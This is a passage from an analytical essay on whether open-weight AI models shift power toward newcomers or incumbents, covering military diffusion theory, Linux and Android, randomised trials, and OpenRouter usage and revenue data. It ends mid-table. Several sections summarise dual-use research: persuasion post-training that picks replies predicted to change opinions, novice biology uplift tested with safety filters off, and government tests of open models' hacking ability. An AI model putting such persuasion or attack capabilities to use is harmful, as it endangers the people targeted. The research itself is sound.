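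One criticism of the theory is that a state or group may decline a technology it could adopt. Horowitz had tested his ideas on suicide bombing, which costs little but requires a group to change how it recruits and fights. He analysed 233 terrorist groups and concluded that older, more rigid ones were less likely to adopt it. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, object that this treats every group that did not adopt the tactic as unable to, when some may have had no use for it.

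Gilli and Gilli also found that Horowitz had measured each group's age from its founding to 2006, even if the group had long ceased to exist. A group that existed only in 1983 therefore counted as 23 years old. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 had formed after 11 September 2001, perhaps with that tactic in mind. When Gilli and Gilli added a measure of how heavily armoured each group's opponent was, as a rough guide to the group's reasons for adopting the tactic, the effect of age was not statistically significant in seven of nine versions of the analysis. They accept that organisation limits the spread of military technology in general, and found in other work that it limited the spread of drone warfare, so their objection weakens one of Horowitz's tests more than the theory.

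Publishing an AI model lowers the financial barrier to using it but leaves the organisational one. An army that downloads a model still has to connect it to its sensors, train its officers and decide which orders a machine may influence. Access to the weights could make much more difference where a use requires little reorganisation. Horowitz considered nuclear weapons very expensive but relatively easy for an organisation to accommodate. Even a crude one gives a state great power, and more states could obtain them as technical knowledge spread and the cost fell. If an open model made a comparably destructive weapon cheap, organisational barriers might do little to protect established powers from new adopters.

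Horowitz's later paper, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine rather than to a particular weapon. A state adopts electricity through thousands of separate uses, not through a single decision like commissioning an aircraft carrier. Small armed forces will be able to adopt some uses of AI even if they can't manage the most demanding ones.

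### Countries that spread a technology through their economies

Electricity is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that improves gradually and finds uses throughout the economy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding proposes a diffusion theory, in which a country's rise depends more on how widely its businesses use such technologies, wherever they were invented, than on dominating a new industry. Other scholars had argued that countries rise through such dominance and the profits it brings. Ding attributes widespread use to "skill infrastructure", the schools, professional bodies and technical standards that produce large numbers of competent engineers.

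His account of the decades before the First World War compares Germany, Britain and the United States. German companies dominated synthetic dyes and were ahead in much of chemistry. American companies did better at spreading machine tools across manufacturing industries. These tools cut metal accurately enough to make interchangeable parts. The United States also trained many ordinary mechanical engineers and agreed on common standards for screws and other parts. It became the leading industrial economy, although it did not have the best scientists of the three.

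The United States also had a huge home market, plenty of coal and iron, and millions of immigrants. These would have encouraged mass production even with worse engineering schools, so it is hard to say how much skills contributed on their own. Ding supports his case with two other industrial revolutions, but three episodes among a few large countries are too few to separate all the possible causes.

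If Ding is right, an open model would help a country roughly in proportion to the number of its firms that can use it. A country with no leading AI laboratory but many capable software engineers could gain more than one with a famous laboratory and little use of AI outside it. Open models would not necessarily end the dominance of the United States and China, since both have many engineers and would gain more than countries with few, even though everyone can download the same model. Ding's theory describes changes in productivity over decades, so it is little help in predicting the effects of a technology that suddenly gives one government a decisive military advantage.

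Horowitz and Ding disagree somewhat about newcomers. In Horowitz's naval history, a country could benefit from having no old fleet, while in Ding's economic history, existing schools and standards were mostly an advantage. A new tax authority might therefore easily organise itself around AI, because it has no old procedures to replace, but still fail to find anyone qualified to run the system.

### Free operating systems and the firms that used them

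Software companies have already been through something like the release of open models. Linus Torvalds, then a student in Helsinki, released the first version of Linux in 1991. It is the core of an operating system, and anyone may use and change it for free. At the time, companies such as Sun Microsystems sold expensive computers with their own versions of Unix, an older system that Linux resembles. Linux did much the same work on cheap machines with standard processors. Sun's business shrank after 2000, and the database company Oracle bought it in 2010. Linux was only one cause of Sun's decline, along with the collapse of the internet boom and the falling price of standard processors.

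IBM also sold its own version of Unix, but it had computers and consulting to sell as well. In the early 2000s it committed about $1 billion to Linux, which it could install on its computers and support through its consultants. In 2019 it paid $34 billion for Red Hat, which had grown by selling support for Linux. The largest new positions went to Amazon and Google, which ran huge data centres on Linux. Amazon also built a business renting computing power to others. The Linux licence obliges anyone who distributes a changed version to share the changes, but a company that only rents out machines running it does not have to. The complementary assets here were the data centres and the skill to run them.

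Microsoft lost less than its executives had feared. Linux became standard on servers but never displaced Windows on office computers, where customers depended on programs written for Windows and manufacturers preinstalled it. Microsoft now also rents out machines that run Linux. Free code did the most damage to incumbents that had little besides the competing code and the machines tied to it.

Android had a larger effect because an incumbent, Google, paid for it and kept control of the software and services around it. Google bought the start-up behind Android in 2005 and offered its Linux-based operating system to phone manufacturers for free. Nokia, which sold about half of the world's smartphones in 2007, gave up its own system and sold its phone business to Microsoft in 2014. BlackBerry and Microsoft's phone system also failed. Apple's iPhone would have hurt all three companies anyway,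 but Android let dozens of manufacturers compete with it without writing their own operating systems. Samsung, already a large electronics company, became the biggest seller of smartphones.

Google used Android mainly to distribute its search engine and app store. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion after finding that manufacturers who wanted the app store had to install Google's search and browser, and could not sell phones running versions of Android that Google had not approved. The EU's General Court upheld most of that decision in 2022. So manufacturers had the legal right to change Android's code, but if they did, they could lose the apps that customers expected.

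After the US government restricted trade with Huawei in 2019, the company could still use Android's open code, but its new phones could no longer carry Google's apps. Its sales outside China collapsed. In China, where phones already came without Google's services, it initially did much better, but restrictions on chips later hurt its sales there too. The contrast suggests that Huawei's foreign sales had depended as much on access to Google's services as on the phones themselves.

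These are single histories with no comparison group, unlike the studies of 3G and facial recognition, so they show how an outcome can come about but not how often it does. Android is a closer precedent than Linux for most open-weight models. Linux has thousands of contributors, many of them employed by rival companies, and no single firm can stop the next version. One company paid for Android, as one company pays to train an open-weight model, and that company can change the terms for the next version. An extra copy of Linux will run on almost any spare computer, whereas a large AI model needs expensive machines for as long as people use it, which puts hardware owners in an even better position than Linux did.

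### When the powerful lost and when they gained

A few conditions recur in these cases. They are hypotheses at most, partly because scholars tend to study technologies with dramatic effects and may overlook those that spread quietly and changed nothing.

3G differs from the aircraft carrier in being much cheaper to use. Phones reached villages, and rural people changed their views of the government more than others did. In cost of use, a small AI model that runs on a phone resembles 3G, while a frontier model is closer to the carrier.

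Skills do not matter as consistently. 3G had its largest effect on people with the least education, who needed no training to watch a video. It had no effect on people with university degrees, who perhaps already knew about the corruption. Skills mattered much more when an organisation had to rebuild its work around the technology, as navies and factories did. An AI model can be used in both ways, since a farmer can ask it a question and a bank can redesign its lending around it. Trials that compare beginners and experts with and without AI can show how much skill a task still demands.

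Most incumbents that gained did so because they controlled a complement to the technology. Google had its app store, and Chinese police had the cameras. Censorship works similarly, because political information is of little use to an opposition that cannot pass it on. None of these incumbents needed to own the technology itself, and Google gave its own away.

For the same release, some of these conditions can also favour the government while others favour its opponents. Suppose a capable model that runs on an ordinary laptop becomes free in a country with a censored internet and a well-equipped police force. Opposition activists could use it to write, translate and plan without leaving records with a foreign company, and the police could use it to sort through everyone's messages. Cost and skills would favour the activists more than they would with a closed model that only the state could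 afford, but the state would still control the network and hold the messages. Based on the evidence from China and from 3G, the government would probably keep its advantage. The same release would be much more dangerous to those in office in a country with a free press and a corrupt government.

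## What experiments and tests show small actors can do with AI

Experiments can show directly what AI adds to the abilities of a shopkeeper, a campaigner or a beginner in a laboratory, by comparing people who have access to it with people who don't. The average gain matters less for the balance of influence than whether weaker participants gain more than stronger ones. Most of the experiments used closed models, so they test access to AI in general. Only a set of persuasion experiments from 2025 and government tests of AI's hacking ability included open-weight models.

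### Advice for small businesses

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran a randomised trial in 2023 with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Half could ask for advice over WhatsApp from an assistant built on GPT-4, a closed model OpenAI had released that March. The others received a standard business guide. The trial detected no overall effect on an index of revenue and profit, with an estimated average gain of 0.05 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16).

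The average combined opposite results for weaker and stronger businesses, which the researchers had planned in advance to compare. Businesses that had been performing below the median lost 0.09 standard deviations (interval 0.03 to 0.15), or nearly 10% of their revenue or profit. Those above the median gained 0.19 (−0.02 to 0.38), or about 15%. The loss is better established than the gain, whose interval includes zero. The difference between the groups, 0.27 (0.06 to 0.48), is fairly clear. If both effects are real, a business making $200 a month would rise to $230 and one making $50 would fall to $45, so the stronger business would earn about five times as much as the weaker one, up from four times.

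*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, which Otis and colleagues published in *Management Science*, reports that weaker and stronger business owners asked similar questions and received similar advice but acted on different parts of it. This replaced the researchers' earlier explanation that weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems. According to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions to cut prices and advertise, which reduced their margins or raised their costs. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business, such as selling cold drinks to people waiting at a car wash. The researchers did not assign these choices at random, so this explanation is less certain than the difference in results between the two groups.

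"Strong" is also relative here, since nineteen out of twenty participants made less than about $340 a month in profit before the trial. The results suggest that AI can widen gaps among very small firms, but they do not show how it affects the gap between those firms and a supermarket chain.

### What newer trials add

The Kenyan trial tested GPT-4, a 2023 model that is now several generations old, and nobody has directly confirmed or overturned its finding. The most similar trials are not finished. Anderson's (2026) registered trial, *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, runs until mid-November 2026. A Tanzanian trial, *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed*, continues until the end of the year.

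*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) covers field experiments on an online retail platform and divides the sellers by annual sales, years on the platform and account size. Smaller and newer sellers often seemed to gain more, but most of the differences could have been due to chance. The task may explain the contrast with Kenya, because help with selling a product online leaves the seller fewer decisions to get wrong than open-ended advice about running a business. J-PAL's *AI for social good* describes ongoing Czech research in which small and mid-sized firms whose workers received AI training increased their profits compared with similar firms. Such training might have helped the weaker Kenyan owners, who received much less guidance on which suggestions to use.

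Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) tested the effect of know-how about AI, rather than access to it, in *Mapping AI into Production*. In an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups, they told some how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. Those start-ups found 44% more uses for AI than the control group, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times the revenue. They also sought about 40% less outside investment. Revenue gains were largest at or above the 90th percentile, so a few very successful companies may account for much of the average gain.

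This is encouraging for newcomers as a group, since a start-up that needs less capital depends less on investors. But the strongest newcomers pulled further ahead of the rest, as in Kenya. The experiment also suggests that users of a free model can still lack knowledge of how to organise work around it, even though that knowledge is easy to share.

AI may also change who starts a business. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compares local areas with more and less exposure to AI before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The more exposed areas gained about five extra new firms per quarter. Small firms accounted for the whole increase, and fewer large firms entered. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) likewise finds more businesses with a single founder, though most of the most successful new ventures still come from teams. Neither study is a randomised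 trial, so other differences between areas or founders may have contributed. Established companies may also lose little market share even when more people enter their markets.

### Training a small open model to persuade

Political persuasion is closer to influence in the ordinary sense. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, in which 76,977 British adults chatted with one of 19 open or closed models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

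The researchers also tested post-training, which is further training after a model's main training on large amounts of text. In one method, they trained a second AI model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least a dozen replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough for a laptop, shifted opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, up from about 6. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger closed model, shifted opinions by about the same amount.

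The method increased how far the small and large versions of Llama moved opinions by 2.3 points on average, a result very unlikely to be due to chance. It added only about 0.6 points for closed models that their developers had already trained extensively, so it narrowed the gap between the two groups. But OpenAI's undisclosed post-training widened the gap again. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, although it was probably no larger than the August version.

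Computing power made less difference. Using ten times as much in a model's main training was associated with an increase of about 1.6 points (1.1 to 2.1). More hardware therefore gives little advantage in a single conversation, which favours small groups more than Bostrom's argument about scarce hardware would suggest. Owners of more hardware can still hold more conversations at once.

The small model still depended partly on closed AI. The second model, which chose the replies, was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on 56,283 conversations through OpenAI's paid service. An open model might do that job too, but the experiments did not test one. At nine minutes each, the conversations took about 8,400 hours, so paying participants £12 an hour would cost roughly £100,000, which a political party could easily afford but a residents' association could not.

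If somebody published the finished system, nobody else would need to pay for the data again. Llama's weights are already public, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which supported the research, does not let its researchers share transcripts with third parties, partly because transcripts labelled with their effect on opinion could help others train persuasive models.

### AI against expert persuaders

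A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested AI against people who are good at persuasion. It analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. The AI persuaders were all closed models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives the average change in agreement with a policy, in points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

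| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change they achieved | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | The topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, and a say in the topics | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

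The AI outperformed the debaters, some of them world champions, by more than the gap between the debaters and the ordinary people. An organisation that could never hire such debaters might therefore outperform them by paying for an AI model. The experiment does not quite prove this, because researchers wrote the AI's instructions, using a strategy that had worked best in the 2025 experiments. But that strategy, offering many facts and arguments, is public and simple.

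Most of the AI's lead seems to come from speed. It wrote almost 300 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching (difference 0.0, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Small open models can also write much faster than people, so they may share some of this advantage, but the 2026 experiments did not include any.

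AI also raised more money than human canvassers. Canvassers from a British fundraising firm and Claude Opus 4.6 each asked participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). A charity too small to employ canvassers could benefit greatly from using AI, but the largest charities could use the same model and contact many more donors.

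The effects faded. Five to ten months later, the change in political attitudes after talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the appeals for Save the Children, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

Hackenburg and colleagues consider several ways persuasive AI could shift power. Rich campaigns might get the best systems first, or cheap access might help grassroots groups compete with better-funded rivals. Even if every campaign had equal access, the companies that supply the models could favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Open weights would reduce the suppliers' power, because a campaign with its own copy of a model does not need the supplier's permission.

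The participants were poor at recognising false claims, and inaccurate claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends largely on whoever builds and deploys the AI. A campaign that uses a downloaded model takes on much of that responsibility.

### Beginners in a laboratory

Fears about open models often concern small groups that want to do serious harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial on biological skills, in which 153 beginners had eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks relevant to both medicine and misuse. Of these, 77 could use the best closed models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks.

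This result leaves open whether AI made a difference. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit both a large reduction and more than a doubling. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI increased success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

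AI made a much clearer difference in tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners who used AI to answer biology questions and write code had about four times the odds of a correct answer (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. They came close to or outperformed human experts on some tests, but AI gave no benefit on one test that required long answers.

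AI therefore seems to narrow the gap between beginners and experts more in written work than in laboratory work. Hong and colleagues' participants, both with and without AI, named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show things that a written answer cannot. Kenyan shop owners also received good written advice, but many of them carried it out badly.

The trial ran with the developers' safety filters switched off, which makes it more relevant to open-weight models, whose users can remove safeguards. The laboratory supplied equipment and materials that a real group would have to obtain, but models have improved since mid-2025, and people may have learned to use them better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

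### How far open models trail in hacking

Cyber attacks need no laboratory, so knowledge is easier to act on. In July 2026 AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks and in simulated company networks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the two models perform about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

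The headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on the short tasks and one almost seven months old in a simulated network. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model for hacking. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It made little effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

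If AI progress speeds up, open models could trail closed ones by fewer months and still fall slightly further behind in ability. Suppose the length of task a model can complete doubles every seven months. With a lag of 6 to 10 months, closed models can then do tasks 1.8 to 2.7 times as long as open models can. If the length doubles every 4.2 months instead, a lag of only 4 to 7 months means closed models can do tasks 1.9 to 3.2 times as long.

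AISI does not expect its estimate to show whether open models will soon match the large advances that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. In a later British and American test, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading American models on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

For a small group, a model's price may matter more than how its capability ranks against other models. At advertised prices, one long run in a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far, but a group with $100 could run it more than 80 times. A hospital looking for faults in its own systems could make similar savings.

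AISI measured what the models did by themselves, so its results do not show how much the models would help a person. A model could make a beginner dangerous but add little to what an expert can already do, or it could be very useful to an expert but too hard for a beginner to direct. The simulated networks also had no staff trying to stop the attack. If open models lag the best closed models by a few months, defenders with access to the closed models have some time to prepare, but the benefit depends on the cost of defence as well as on the models.

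### From performance to political influence

A person who performs better in an experiment does not necessarily gain influence over a government or a market. For example, a car-wash owner whose profits rise by 15% has no more say over taxes than before. Even persuasion, the most political of these skills, depends on reaching people. If 1% of voters chatted with a campaign's AI for 15 minutes and each moved 13 points toward the campaign's position, average agreement among all voters would rise by 0.13 points. If the effect then faded as it did in the 2026 experiments, about 0.02 points of that rise would remain after ten months.

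Whether AI helps a small campaign catch up depends on what the campaign lacks. For example, a group might have 10,000 people on its mailing list but only enough volunteers to talk to 500 of them, while a party has a million contacts and enough staff to talk to them all. Without AI, the party holds 2,000 times as many conversations as the group. If AI can talk to everyone on both lists, the group is no longer limited by its number of volunteers, but the party still holds 100 times as many conversations because it has 100 times as many contacts.

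Established companies often control access to those contacts. The Kenyan trial recruited participants through Facebook advertisements and delivered the advice over WhatsApp, both owned by Meta. A free open model could have replaced GPT-4 in that trial, but the researchers would still have needed a way to reach the business owners.

Most of these experiments also gave AI to some people while their rivals went without. In Kenya, only about 320 businesses in the whole country received the assistant. If every car wash sold cold drinks, none would attract many extra customers that way. Each participant in the persuasion experiments heard from one side only, whereas in an election the other side could use its own AI to persuade the same voter. A published model is available to established parties and companies as well as to their challengers.

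## What market data show about usage, revenue and prices

Market data show which models people pay for and who receives the money, but they are incomplete because closed developers rarely publish detailed usage figures and nobody can count what people run on their own machines. The best public source is OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers send requests to hundreds of open and closed models. It charges each supplier's price plus a fee, which was 5.5% in late 2025.

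### Closed models led in 2025

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, analysed OpenRouter's daily figures from May to September 2025. They measured usage in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, which suppliers charge for. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue, as they cost roughly six times as much per token as open models. In the week of 14 September, customers spent $2.7 million on Anthropic's models and $76,000 on those of DeepSeek, the highest-earning open developer.

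Differences in quality explain only part of why open models are used less than closed ones. Open models averaged about 90% of the closed models' score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. After adjusting for price and test scores, Nagle and Yue estimated that open models were used 63% to 88% less than comparable closed ones, although the results were not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis.

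Open models are cheap largely because hosts compete with one another. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, and each could undercut the others. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had five listings, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set the price.

*Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) lists several reasons customers may have stayed with more expensive models: the work of switching, trust in familiar brands, contracts that protect the buyer, lack of awareness of the newest open models, and unease about Chinese models, which government pressure can reinforce. The OpenRouter data do not show which of these reasons mattered. Some would weaken as buyers learn more, but others, such as a contract that makes the supplier liable for failures, are benefits worth paying for.

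### The estimate of $24.8 billion in unused savings

Nagle and Yue also estimated how much customers could have saved by switching to open models. For each of 14 weeks in the summer of 2025, they took every closed model in use and looked for an open model that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less. If they found one, they assumed all of the closed model's tokens would move to it and multiplied the number of tokens by the difference in price.

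OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cost $2.00 per million tokens, while an open Qwen model from Alibaba cost $0.18 and scored higher on the GPQA benchmark (75% versus 67%). A customer who switched a billion tokens of usage from GPT-4.1 to the Qwen model would have paid $180 instead of $2,000.

They repeated the exercise with four benchmarks and three ways of choosing the replacement: the best performer, the cheapest, and the best value for money. Customers' total spending fell by between 57.4% and 80.0%, with a median of 70.6%. The researchers then applied the median to the whole market for paid access to language models, which they put at $35.1 billion for 2025:

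0.706 × $35.1 billion = $24.8 billion.

The market figure is based on a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in OpenRouter, and assumes exponential growth through the rest of the year. Two other ways of estimating the market widen the range of possible savings to $20.1–48.3 billion.

This last step is the weakest because it assumes that everyone else behaves like OpenRouter's customers, and OpenRouter handles at most about 1% of spending on such access. People who join a marketplace for switching models are probably more willing than most to try open ones, which would make the estimate too low. But large companies that buy directly from a closed developer may get discounts that the listed prices do not show.

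The calculation also assumes that customers care only about price and test scores. It leaves out the cost of switching, as Nagle acknowledged in an interview for Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*. It also assumes that prices stay fixed, although closed developers would probably cut theirs if many customers began to leave. Some customers could have saved money by switching to a cheaper closed model.

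For the distribution of influence, the $24.8 billion is mainly a transfer that would have gone from closed developers to their customers. Open models were already saving people far less than that. Nagle and Yue estimate that if open models had vanished in 2025, their users would have paid an extra $350 million to $1.23 billion for closed substitutes. That estimate excludes any price cuts that closed developers had already made because open rivals existed.

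### Open models took most of the tokens in 2026

In December 2025 the venture investor Tunguz (2025) found that open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens was still steady, and concluded that customers responded only weakly to price. But six months later, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, Tunguz (2026) found that open-weight models accounted for 69.1% of the tokens he could classify in the latest week, and closed models for 30.9%.

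The lead lasted into the summer. According to Mozilla, eight of OpenRouter's ten most-used models in August were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those. On 3 August, DeepSeek overtook Google in number of requests, ending Google's 51-week lead. IT之家's *全球最大 AI 聚合平台 OpenRouter 正式并入 Stripe* (2026) reports that OpenRouter handled about 790 trillion tokens in October across open and closed models, 37% more than in September.

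About 76% of the October tokens came from AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps and often reread long files. An agent can use thousands of times as many tokens as a person asking a question, so whoever pays for it has a strong reason to look for a cheap model. Token counts therefore give a lot of weight to a few heavy users, and open models' share of tokens could rise even if most customers changed nothing.

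No single open-model company has held on to the gains. DeepSeek's share of open-model tokens fell from almost 80% in early 2025 to 40% by the end of that year. MiniMax and Moonshot's Kimi models led for a while, and then releases from Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek changed the order again. Tunguz noticed that use jumps when a new model appears, because developers try it immediately. Easy switching let open-model companies take tokens from Google and Anthropic, and it also lets them take tokens from each other.

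It is unclear how far the reversal extends beyond OpenRouter. A bank that uses only Claude, for example, has little need for a marketplace and can buy from Anthropic or a cloud company. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) decided against using OpenRouter's figures because its users and selection of models are limited and the figures are skewed towards models that are hard to access elsewhere. Tunguz thought that open models still accounted for only a fraction of all use.

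### Why most of the tokens can bring in little of the revenue

Open models can process a large majority of tokens but earn a small share of revenue, because they cost less per token. In the summer of 2025, closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. The table applies those prices to 100 million tokens, divided between open and closed models in three ways.

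| Open share of tokens | Spending on open models | Spending on closed models | Open share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.7% (average, May to September 2025) | $4.75 | $147.55 | 3% |
| 69.1% (June 2026) | $15.89 | $57.47 | 22% |
| 89.0% (equal revenue) | $20.47 | $20.47 | 50% |

With the June 2026 mix, open models process more than two-thirds of tokens and earn about a fifth of revenue. They would need 89% of tokens to earn half. This example is rough because it uses only input token prices, and output tokens cost more. For 2025, it gives open models 3% of revenue, while Nagle and Yue measured 4%.

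Closed developers can also lose share and still earn more. In the table, spending on closed models falls from $147.55 to $57.47 because total usage stays at 100 million tokens. If total usage grew 2.6-fold, spending on closed models would be about the same as before. OpenRouter (2026) reports that its volume has grown at least tenfold every year since its founding. At unchanged prices, tenfold growth would almost quadruple spending on closed models, even with their smaller share.

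On 16 August 2026 DeepSeek raised its price for written output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times its previous level, which Mozilla calls the first rise in the list price of an open model. If the average price of open models in the example tripled to $0.69, they would earn 45% of the revenue on the June mix. Other hosts have the same weights and can undercut DeepSeek, but only if they have spare machines and can run the model more cheaply.

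Open models also account for a larger share of revenue than their developers receive, because independent hosts such as Together AI supply the complementary asset and keep what customers pay them, unless the licence requires them to pay the developer.

### Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

The two largest sellers of closed models kept growing through the reversal. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which summarises press accounts of an investor presentation, reports that OpenAI's revenue rose by around 50% to about $10 billion. Both quarterly figures are unaudited.

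Spending through OpenRouter is small compared with Anthropic's revenue. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates OpenRouter's own annual revenue at $140 million as of July. If all of that came from a 5.5% fee, customers were spending about $2.5 billion a year through OpenRouter on open and closed models combined. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue corresponds to almost $68 billion a year. Even if every OpenRouter customer switched completely to open models, Anthropic's revenue would barely fall unless its direct customers switched too.

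By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months, compared with about 950 a year earlier. Existing customers were spending around nine times as much as they had the year before.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, after growing by about 145% in the second. Cheap open models may have contributed to the slowdown, but OpenAI's growth sped up in the same months, which makes a general move away from closed models unlikely. Some of Anthropic's customers may have switched to OpenAI, and growth of 145% in a quarter was unlikely to last anyway.

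Profits look more vulnerable than sales to competition from open models. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, and OpenAI lost $10.9 billion. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion in the coming years, nearly all of it on computing power, and it will owe that money even if competition forces its prices down. OpenAI has already introduced GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for high-volume jobs such as processing invoices, at half the price of two of its other models. A slightly weaker open model is most likely to be good enough for this kind of routine work, though OpenAI may have priced Terra low just because it is cheap to run.

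### How far open models trail, and where they get stuck

Open models have become quicker to match closed ones. Nagle and Yue found that the best open model took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed one on GPQA in the first half of 2024, 17 weeks in the second half and 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. Mozilla reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag for 2026 at about four months across many benchmarks combined. That is close to the British government's estimate of four to seven months for hacking. These measures differ too much to show whether the lag has changed since 2025.

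Mozilla's own estimate, based on METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete, is that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. With that lag, closed models can do tasks about 1.74 times as long. If the best closed model completes 12-hour tasks half of the time, the best open one completes tasks of about seven hours half of the time. Mozilla also found that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in a little under a year, but this calculation is simplified and based on few models.

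How far open models lag behind closed ones varies widely by kind of work. Moonshot's K3 went straight to first place in a ranking where developers compare website code without knowing which model wrote it. On professional tasks graded by experts, it scored 92 Elo points below Anthropic's Fable 5, which means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. In a test of finding several facts in a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. A law firm that searches thousands of pages therefore has a good reason to pay for a closed model, though a web designer may not.

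In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research company SlashData, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed models to reach production, meaning a service that real users depend on. Larger companies got closed models into production more reliably than smaller ones, while company size made no such difference with open models.

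Mozilla attributes this to a lack of good tools. The most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure, named by 27% of respondents, while 24% named maintenance, 23% the difficulty of deploying and hosting a model, and only 17% poor performance. People who had given up on open models named cost about as often as those who had kept them, but complained more about day-to-day operation. Mozilla promotes open AI and has reason to prefer blaming the tools over the quality of the models, so an independent survey would be useful. If Mozilla is right, hosting companies could close much of the gap by doing the difficult work for their customers, who would then depend on the host.

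### Downloads by country

Download data capture some of what OpenRouter misses, including models that people run themselves. Longpre and colleagues obtained the full download history of the model-sharing site Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted one download per user per day and ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because old software keeps fetching outdated models automatically. The table gives shares of downloads by the uploader's location.

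| Uploader | All downloads since 2020 | Models created August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffiliated individuals | 38.7% | 33.8% |
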